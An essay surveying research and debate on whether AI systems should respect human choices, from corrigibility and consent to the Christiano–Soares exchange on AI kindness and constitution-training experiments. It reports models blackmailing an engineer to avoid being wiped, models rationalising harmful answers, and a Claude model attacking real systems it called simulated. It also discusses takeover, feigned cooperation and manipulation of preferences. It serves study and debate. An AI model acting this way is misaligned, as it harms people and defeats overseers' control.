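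Some researchers think current AI assistants shouldn't always agree to make a decision for a user. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test in which a user asks a model to make an important life decision for her and says she will act on its answer. Models score well if they leave the decision to her. In early trials they consistently did, so the researchers made the test harder by adding arguments for why the model should decide, such as that the user was stressed.

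The researchers give two kinds of reason for this standard. They assume that people shouldn't rely on present models for consequential decisions after one brief exchange, a concern about results that would no longer apply if models became good enough. They also want the user to remain the source of her own actions, which would matter however good the models became. A test that doesn't separate these reasons can't show what a much better model should do. The test also penalizes a model for following the user's expressed wish, so an assistant trained to pass it might insist on leaving the choice to someone who, after careful thought, would rather not make it.

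The off-switch game also assumes that the machine is trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a machine is a difficult open problem, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead specifies a small set of utility functions and shows that they guarantee corrigibility in a one-round version of the game where the assistant and the person may have different information. Designs like these could keep an AI correctable even if its designers had misjudged how much people care about making their own decisions, but the AI may still make most of those decisions while it is on.

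### Following what the person wants now

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano proposed an "act-based" agent, which largely avoids having to sort means from ends. It considers what its user wants in the short term, including how she wants the agent to behave. When she presses the off button, it turns off because she wants it to. It doesn't have to treat the button as evidence about her deeper values, so it has no reason to stop obeying once it is confident what those values are.

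*Act based agents* describes the preferences such an agent follows as instrumental. If Ruth wants to pick her own holiday, the agent lets her, whether she wants this for its own sake or because she expects to choose well. If she gets tired of planning and wants to book, the agent books the holiday. It would therefore avoid both errors in ordinary cases, as long as it predicts her reactions correctly.

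Christiano thinks these predictions are fairly easy, because an AI doesn't need a detailed model of its user to guess that she doesn't want to be deceived. He contrasts his design with an AI that is meant to share its user's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If such an AI gets those values slightly wrong, it has a reason to resist her when she tries to correct it. His act-based agent, with the same misunderstanding, would still know that she wants it to understand her better. Christiano therefore expects corrigible agents to become more corrigible over time and to build corrigible successors.

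The argument is informal, and Christiano didn't expect it to convince everyone. He attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky the worry that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then reinterpret the principle in some unforeseen way when it became more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasoned and wouldn't be a principle for it to reconsider, but he granted that a learned habit of this kind could fail in unfamiliar situations. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) revisits the proposal and warns that it sounds much simpler than it is.

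A user's short-term wishes can also conflict with one another. The smoker who asked his flatmate to hide the cigarettes may beg for them at midnight. An assistant that follows his current wishes would seemingly have to hand them over, unless it gave more weight to the wish he expressed when calm. To do that, it would need a view about which of his wishes matter more, and the design seemed attractive partly because it didn't need one.

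### Asking for consent, and respecting a refusal

Another approach is for an AI to act only with informed consent. Before the AI carried out a plan, the person would have to want it and understand its likely consequences. Ruth could then refuse an excellent job without having to show that she valued deciding for its own sake, and her twin could agree to let the AI find her a job.

Consent takes time, though. If a machine made 500 small decisions a day for Ruth and took 20 seconds to explain each, she would spend nearly three hours listening. To avoid that, she would have to agree to whole classes of decisions in advance, such as everything to do with groceries, and she would understand less of what she was agreeing to.

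It isn't clear how well a person must understand her choice for others to respect her autonomy by following it. Most people assume that someone who decides out of ignorance isn't fully deciding for herself, but James Stacey Taylor denies this in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. If he is right, a machine could respect Ruth's autonomy by acting on her consent even when she is badly informed. There might still be good reasons to inform her, such as helping her get what she wants more often, but they would concern the results of her choices rather than her autonomy.

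Differences in power also complicate consent. *Consent across power differentials* notes that many familiar cases in which consent matters, such as advertising and colonisation, involve a stronger party that wants something for itself, and asks what respect for autonomy requires of a powerful being that means well. Ruth's machine might be able to predict which wording would make her agree to almost anything. Her agreement would then reveal little about her, even if everything the machine told her was true.

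Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, wants machines to learn people's preferences about how their whole lives go and to help satisfy them. Wright (2023) argues in *Humanity Compatible* that machines should instead model people as autonomous in Kant's sense, able to choose their ends and act for moral reasons.

Wright describes a patient who refuses a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain, though she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. A machine that aims to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. If she has strong preferences against manipulation, the machine might instead help her overcome her fear so that she stops objecting. Wright thinks this would still treat her choice as a means to her health. A Kantian machine would put her refusal first and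 offer help with her fear second. It would assume that she wants to be happy and that the treatment would help, but not that she has chosen the treatment.

A preference-satisfying machine could do the same if it gave enough weight to c, but the two designs differ when the stakes are higher. If the treatment is worth 1,000 and deciding is worth 100, the preference-satisfying machine will override a refusal whenever it is confident enough that the refusal is unwise. The Kantian machine won't, even if the patient may die of a treatable illness. Those who find that unacceptable could allow exceptions for people who can't decide for themselves, such as the toddler in the car, but the machine would then have to judge whether a terrified patient is one of them.

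### Recording why people want things

All these designs would work better with information about why Ruth wanted to decide, which a ranking of her options leaves out. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking is the same whether someone puts work before friends out of ambition or under pressure from others.

Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which would represent how a person's values support one another and distinguish them from passing urges, fads and addictions. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user asking about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. They also find written principles, which some AI companies already give their models, inadequate because ordinary text doesn't specify what a value is or how it relates to other values.

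Such a model could store Ruth's wish to choose her own holiday as a means to a good holiday, as part of running her own life, or as both, but the machine would still have to find out which is right. Edelman and colleagues observe that one could ask a person to make endless comparisons, and that nobody can pick the informative ones without some theory of what values are like. A good question for Ruth would be whether she would still want to choose if the machine were sure to pick the same holiday, though she might not know the answer. Thick models are also still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

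*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, suggests what evidence a machine could look for. It describes preferences as having layers, including momentary wants, instrumental goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Psychologists have found that people often keep a goal while freely changing how they pursue it. If Ruth happily stops choosing restaurants once an app chooses them just as well, choosing them was probably a means. If she won't let an app choose her work even when it would choose just as well, making that choice may be part of her sense of who she is. The test isn't conclusive, because people also cling to means out of habit or distrust. But it allows the answer to vary between kinds of decisions, which a single number c for all of Ruth's decisions would not.

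### Shaping the preferences it satisfies

A machine can also satisfy Ruth's preferences by changing them. Neth leaves this possibility out of his analysis but mentions that Rob might have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy. Russell similarly worries that social media systems that maximise engagement may gain by making their users more predictable. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped create.

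Adding c to the off-switch game doesn't remove this incentive. For the machine that is 60% sure that a job is good for Ruth, with e at 0.05 and c at 1, deferring to her is worth 6.5. If it could first spend a few months making her certain to love the job, and then asked her, deferring would be worth 9.5 + 1 = 10.5 by her new preferences. Ruth would still make the decision herself and nobody would touch the off switch, but the machine would score higher.

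The score rises only because the machine uses Ruth's later preferences, as with the pebble pill. If it used her present ones, it would have no reason to change her in this way, but it might discourage her from changing at all. The other designs offer some protection. An act-based agent wouldn't manipulate Ruth if it predicted that she would object, and a Kantian machine would refuse because manipulation undermines autonomy. Both work best against influence that someone could recognise and describe, and it is harder to object to many small recommendations when she likes each one.

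Even a machine that tried to leave Ruth's preferences alone would probably affect them. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak. People also judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. So a machine that asks Ruth which job she prefers may help create the preference it records.

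One could tell the machine to count only the preferences Ruth would have regardless of what it did, which would exclude wants it had induced. But if she talks to it every day for years, few of her preferences may qualify, and the machine would have to work out what she would have wanted if it had never existed. Kanwal and Tran therefore accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and try to define which influence is acceptable. They propose, among other things, that people's values should stay coherent as they change, rest on accurate beliefs, and be ones they endorse on reflection. Ruth might well endorse her new tastes on reflection, but if the machine also chooses what she reads while she reflects, it could strongly influence that judgment too.

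## Would an AI come to respect human preferences by reasoning?

In every design for Ruth's machine so far, someone has to make it care about her preferences or her choices. If reason supports caring about them, a machine that reasons well enough might come to do so on its own. Many AI safety researchers doubt this because of the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

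A final goal is the same as a terminal value, and intelligence here means skill at working out how to achieve goals. The thesis implies only that combinations such as a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips, like Clippy, are possible. It doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely, and we can't use it to predict which goals a particular way of training an AI will produce.

If respect for preferences is an arbitrary terminal value, making an AI more intelligent won't give it that respect. Either its developers must build it in, or the AI must pick it up in training, for example by learning from human writing. An AI without it would be like Ruth's twin but far more powerful, and nobody could point to a mistake in its reasoning.

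### Arguments that fail to persuade

Suppose instead that Korsgaard or Smith is right, and every agent has reason to respect other agents' choices. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent can be very good at achieving its goals without responding to every reason it has. Clippy would be making a mistake by ignoring others' choices, but perhaps it would still make just as many paperclips.

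Clippy could even accept the argument. If it always takes the action that leads to the most paperclips, believing that it ought to respect people affects its choices only by changing its predictions. For example, it might use the argument to predict how people who find it convincing will behave. A Kantian could reply that an agent who recognises a reason and isn't moved by it isn't fully rational. That may be so, but Clippy would still choose whatever leads to the most paperclips.

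Clippy might also avoid being persuaded. Like the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues described, it judges any change to itself by its present goal. If respecting people would mean making 1% fewer paperclips, it has a reason to avoid arguments that might persuade it to respect them. Some of the arguments' premises may also not apply to it. Korsgaard starts from agents who step back from their desires and treat their ends as worth pursuing, but a system that just ranks plans by a score may do neither.

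Unlike Clippy, present language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about how to treat people, and their behaviour depends partly on the reasons people give them. A sound argument is therefore more likely to affect them than to affect Clippy. Unsound arguments can affect them too, and users have often talked them into breaking their rules.

### A millionth of one's resources

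An AI might end up with a little respect for human preferences even if it didn't reason its way to it and nobody intended it. In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued about how likely this is. Soares had argued in his essay "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" that wanting all kinds of beings to flourish is a human value, and that an AI won't adopt it just by being intelligent. He thinks some people assume an AI will have this value even though they don't expect it to care about vanilla ice cream.

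Christiano granted that an AI wouldn't acquire such values automatically. He objected to a stronger claim, which he associated with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI that took control would care so little about people that it would kill them to use their atoms. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping weak agents get what they want. People kill cows when this serves their other goals, but he thinks they also care slightly about what actual cows want. He estimated that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources in total on helping weak agents. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he asked what makes humans so unusual.

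Even a single example, such as humans, can be strong evidence about how common kindness is among intelligent species. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only one intelligent species in a million is kind, and thinks there is a 1% chance that half of all intelligent species are. If humans are a random draw and turn out to be kind, she should now be more than 99.9% sure that half are kind. However, this is evidence about AI systems only if they come from the same population as humans, which is the point in dispute.

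Another possible objection is that people may be picking a trait they happen to have and expecting to find it everywhere, just as a species that loved art might predict that its AI would love art. Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it will be kind, so humans didn't choose the question because of their own kindness.

Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a long list of circumstances. For example, our ancestors traded favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts, and they used empathy to predict one another. He thought other minds were unlikely to share so many circumstances. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that if many circumstances each add a little kindness, other species will have some of the same ones or others like them, and the more there are, the less the total will vary relative to its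 average. If ten circumstances each add a random amount between 0 and 1, the average total is 5, and only about one species in 400 falls below 2.5. With a single circumstance, a quarter of species would fall below half the average.

If kindness instead requires all ten, a species with an even chance of each would have only one chance in 1,024 of being kind. An AI might also lack all ten because it didn't evolve as a social animal. Christiano answered that AI training could produce kindness in its own way, since the systems imitate people and developers reward them for behaviour that people like.

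He found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors weren't very intelligent, but developers keep training an AI after it becomes intelligent. Christiano didn't think this would matter unless kindness was a disadvantage in training. But he agreed that if developers trained an AI for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability, it would eventually stop being kind.

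### Which preferences, and satisfied how?

Soares replied that there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences of weak agents", and that most would be bad for us. An AI could grant everyone's wishes, but perhaps only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. It could go by what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want after long reflection. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares expects humans to settle such questions in a particular way that depends on accidents of human nature, and AI systems to settle them differently.

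He also doubts that humans care about preferences for their own sake. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He guesses that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it about friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. This resembles the experiment in which choice architects cared about other people's welfare but judged it by their own standards. It also means that people wouldn't be safe just because their preferences took few resources to satisfy, since the AI might prefer to spend those resources on something slightly different.

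Christiano thought this misdescribed how people help. Most people try another plan if the creatures they are trying to help dislike the first one. He thought it would be unusual to press on with help that its recipients found as bad as murder, though some utilitarians might. He added that in practice, respecting someone's preferences often involves autonomy and self-determination, so an AI could avoid killing people without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant pointed out that anyone afraid of getting an alien's preferences wrong could leave the alien alone.

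Soares was more worried about a series of changes in which the aliens agreed to every step but ended up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Many teenagers, for example, would permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy if they could. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive and change them in ways it liked, instead of killing them. He said the probability of this was plausibly at least one in a thousand, based on Christiano's argument.

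His objection works better against an AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences than against one that leaves people to make their own choices. An AI trying to satisfy Ruth's preferences must decide which of them count and what to do when they change, while one that leaves her alone mostly needs to know what counts as interference. That isn't a trivial question either, but an AI could get some of the details wrong without doing anything Ruth would find terrible.

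### Would an AI's kindness survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka raised a different doubt in the same discussion. He thought it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would care about the preferences of existing beings. But he expected the AI to lose this concern as it became more powerful and revised its concepts. It might ask why beings that happen to exist should matter more than all the beings it could create. It might also decide that the best recipient of its kindness was some idealised version of a human rather than any real one.

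Habryka compared this to religion. Someone from an earlier age might find it harsh that modern people set nothing aside for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people don't feel they have abandoned any of their values, because they no longer believe these beings exist. Habryka expects the concepts of "preference", "agent" and even "existing" to look similarly confused to a mind that understands the world much better.

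Christiano took this to be a claim about humans as much as about AI systems, and he rejected it. He didn't believe people would collectively give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings, given enough time to reflect. He thought utilitarians typically treated existing and merely possible beings alike, but few other people did. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also thought most humans would, on reflection, want to preserve existing people who wanted to live. He added that people might make binding promises before they had finished reflecting.

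Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would guide its own reflection towards something recognisably kind, since it wouldn't begin a process whose result it would find horrifying. Habryka replied that the result needn't seem horrifying to the AI. He knows people who came to believe, through reflection, that only pleasure and pain matter. They endorse that view, but he finds it horrifying. This fits the model in which two people with slightly different starting points reach opposite extremes through reflection. If humans can end up that far apart, an AI could end up even further from us. But this uncertainty also makes it hard to be confident that kindness would disappear.

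The disagreement had narrowed by the following year, when Yudkowsky published a post arguing that superintelligent AI wouldn't leave even a little sunlight for Earth. A participant in a follow-up discussion recalled him saying that he expected something like kindness to be fairly common among evolved creatures but almost absent from AI systems trained by current methods. If so, the main question is now how training affects kindness, rather than how rare kindness is among minds in general.

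Several people in that discussion expected competition to remove any small amount of kindness, because AI systems that used no resources on humans would grow faster and build more successors. But selection against a very small disadvantage is slow. If kind systems grow by one millionth less in each generation, it takes about 693,000 generations for their numbers to halve relative to the others. If they grow by 1% less, it takes only 69. One participant pointed out that kindness would take the largest share of an AI's resources at the start, when Earth is nearly all it has, so selection against kindness would be strongest while humans were still in the way.

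Another objection was that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare but far more on farming animals. Even if Christiano is right that an AI would probably care a little about what people want, it could care much more about something that hurts them.

### Respecting boundaries

Vladimir Nesov, who also took part in the 2023 discussion, thought preferences were the wrong place to start. He suggested that, as a first approximation, a strong agent should leave a weak one and its surroundings alone, then work out which outside influences wouldn't corrupt the weak agent. He connected this with Andrew Critch's research on boundaries.

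In Critch's model, a boundary separates the inside of a living system from its environment, and it stays intact as long as little information crosses it except through the system's own perceptions and actions. Skin, the walls of a house and a country's borders can all be boundaries in roughly this sense. Critch considers boundaries more basic than preferences because outsiders can often observe boundaries directly but have to infer preferences from behaviour. An electrician may enter Ruth's house to do repairs she has agreed to, but he may not come back later to unplug her heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault.

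*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* argues that many agents would come to respect each other's boundaries. One of its examples is a poker player who pretends to call a bet to see how the other players react. If the table lets him get away with it, honest players will leave for one where they can trust people, so groups that enforce the norm gain players from groups that don't. The post compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. If the post is right, an AI could come to respect people's boundaries by reasoning about its own interests, without valuing anyone's preferences.

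This argument depends on what the other side can do in response. Suppose an AI deals with people repeatedly, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Respecting their boundaries is worth 3 a round to the AI, for an expected total of 30. Violating them is worth 5 a round, but each violation may lead others to shut the AI out, after which it gets only 1 a round.

| Chance that a violation gets the AI shut out | Expected total if it keeps violating | Expected total if it respects boundaries |
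|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 30 |
| 5% | 37.6 | 30 |
| 20% | 24.3 | 30 |
| 100% | 14 | 30 |

The AI does better by respecting people's boundaries if the chance of being shut out is above about 11%. Humanity can't easily leave Earth the way a poker player can leave the table. If people have no power and nobody else acts on their behalf, the chance of being shut out is zero, and the AI does better by violating their boundaries however long the relationship lasts.

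Other AI systems might punish the violator, especially if they feared becoming weak themselves one day. But they could also agree on a norm that protected only those able to retaliate. Humans, for example, have elaborate rules about one another's bodies and property, but these rules give cows very little protection. So agents of similar strength could plausibly converge on boundaries, but this would do little to protect Ruth from a machine that no longer needs anything from her.

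### Being nicer than Clippy

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) defends an ethic of respecting boundaries but doesn't claim that many agents would converge on it. He asks what human niceness consists of, and thinks a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it.

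Carlsmith imagines law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips, which they stack in their garages and back gardens. Someone who thinks this is a waste of metal still shouldn't stop them. He calls the wish to stop them a "meddling preference", because it concerns what other people do with what is rightfully theirs. He thinks a visitor to a planet of peaceful paperclip-makers who never suffered should mostly leave them alone, even if the visitor would much prefer a planet full of joy.

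The example separates two fears about AI. One is that an AI will kill people and take their property, violating boundaries that nearly every society protects. The other is that an AI will respect those boundaries but compete for resources, turning distant, unclaimed galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks the second outcome would also be a catastrophic waste, but he doesn't think it would justify the same kind of resistance. An AI that respected boundaries could therefore leave Ruth safe at home but fill the rest of the universe with things she didn't value.

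According to Carlsmith, the practical benefits of niceness often depend on the parties having broadly similar power. He thinks this may be true of humans and AI systems during important stages on the way to very advanced AI, so niceness might help both sides then. He also suggests that people now value niceness for its own sake partly because it was useful in the past. An AI could similarly learn to respect people while it needed them and keep the habit afterwards, although nothing guarantees that it would.

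In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes listed reasons why cooperation might stop being worthwhile. A person who wants allies has to be charming or share the gains, but an AI can make copies of itself. An AI might also be able to pretend to be cooperative for years and then betray everyone at the right moment. Few humans can do this, because most have sincere social feelings and most of the rest are impatient. Byrnes also wondered how one AI could prove to another that the code it had shown was its own. Carl Shulman answered that the two could openly build a third AI to carry out their agreement and gradually hand over their resources to it. That might keep powerful AI systems honest with one another, but it would help humans only if they were a party to the agreement.

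### What developers write down

Developers often write a document describing how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the model to follow it rather than wait for it to discover respect for people. Anthropic replaced the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The previous one, from 2023, was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Fortune, 2026).

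The new document relies more on explanation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it tries to explain its reasoning because it wants Claude to understand and "ideally agree" with it. When it announced the document, the company said that to exercise good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. In one of its examples, described by The Decoder, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic might learn to care more about following the rule than about helping the person.

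Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate, so it thinks clear rules make most sense where mistakes would be very harmful or where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, and for now it gives not undermining human oversight priority over ethics. Anthropic hopes Claude will be persuaded by its reasons but doesn't rely on that.

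### Training with reasons and without them

If explanations help a model apply a value in new situations, training on reasons should work better than training on the right behaviour alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* with fictional scenarios that tempted models to misbehave. In one, an AI learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him, arguing that they couldn't pursue their goals if they no longer existed.

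Across three tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, with about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), lowered it to about 1%.

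Another training set, in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did equally well with only 3 million tokens, although it was much less like the tests. After training on it, a model facing the Kyle scenario concluded that the company's new leaders had a right to change direction and that it should let the wipe go ahead. At least in what it wrote, the model showed something close to the respect for other people's decisions that Darwall describes.

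The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. To produce the more reflective examples, the researchers gave the assistant extra instructions, such as to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans, then removed those instructions before training. The answers may also have been better in other ways. The quality of the advice mattered, because when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

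Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made a more controlled comparison. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, with the same five rules. These included avoiding harm and being honest, as well as preferring certain cheeses and favouring America, which were chosen to make the effects of training easy to measure. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third justified the other rules by American interests, for example by saying that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

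The models learned to repeat their reasons but behaved much alike. When asked to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the one with reasons about America cited American interests. The researchers then rewarded each model for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, compared with 60% for the models with constitutions. By 120 steps there was almost no difference. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm was about as slow to change, so the rule itself doesn't explain the delay.

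When the models with constitutions gave harmful answers, 92% of the time they first argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same training, did so 34% of the time. So models that had learned the reasons for a rule could still find reasons to break it. Khursheed and colleagues also mention a recent incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems because it had argued that they were simulated.

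These results support Christiano's concession that training can remove kindness if it makes kindness a liability. They are weaker evidence against explaining rules, because the experiment used one model and trained it only once on each constitution. National interest is also an odd reason to avoid harming people, and a better reason might have held up better.

Other research suggests that explanations can help. Researchers at Anthropic proposed training a model on documents that discuss what its specification requires and why, before showing it examples of good behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues report that this team compared bare rules with the same rules plus the values behind them, and found that the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule in order to break it. But in that comparison, the team didn't go on to reward the models for breaking their rules. Kutasov and colleagues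 found that the benefits of their training lasted through further training, but the further training rewarded harmlessness. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

None of these experiments tests whether an argument can give an AI a concern it lacks. The models had already learned from human writing, which is full of concern for what people want, so training on reasons may have strengthened a concern they already had. We also don't know whether the reasons a model writes down cause its behaviour. A more direct experiment would train similar models on equally well-written arguments for and against respecting people's choices, without examples of the behaviour. If both sets worked equally well, the models would be learning whatever someone taught them. If only the better arguments worked, that would be some evidence that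 the quality of the reasoning matters, though a model trained on human writing might just find the familiar conclusion easier to learn.
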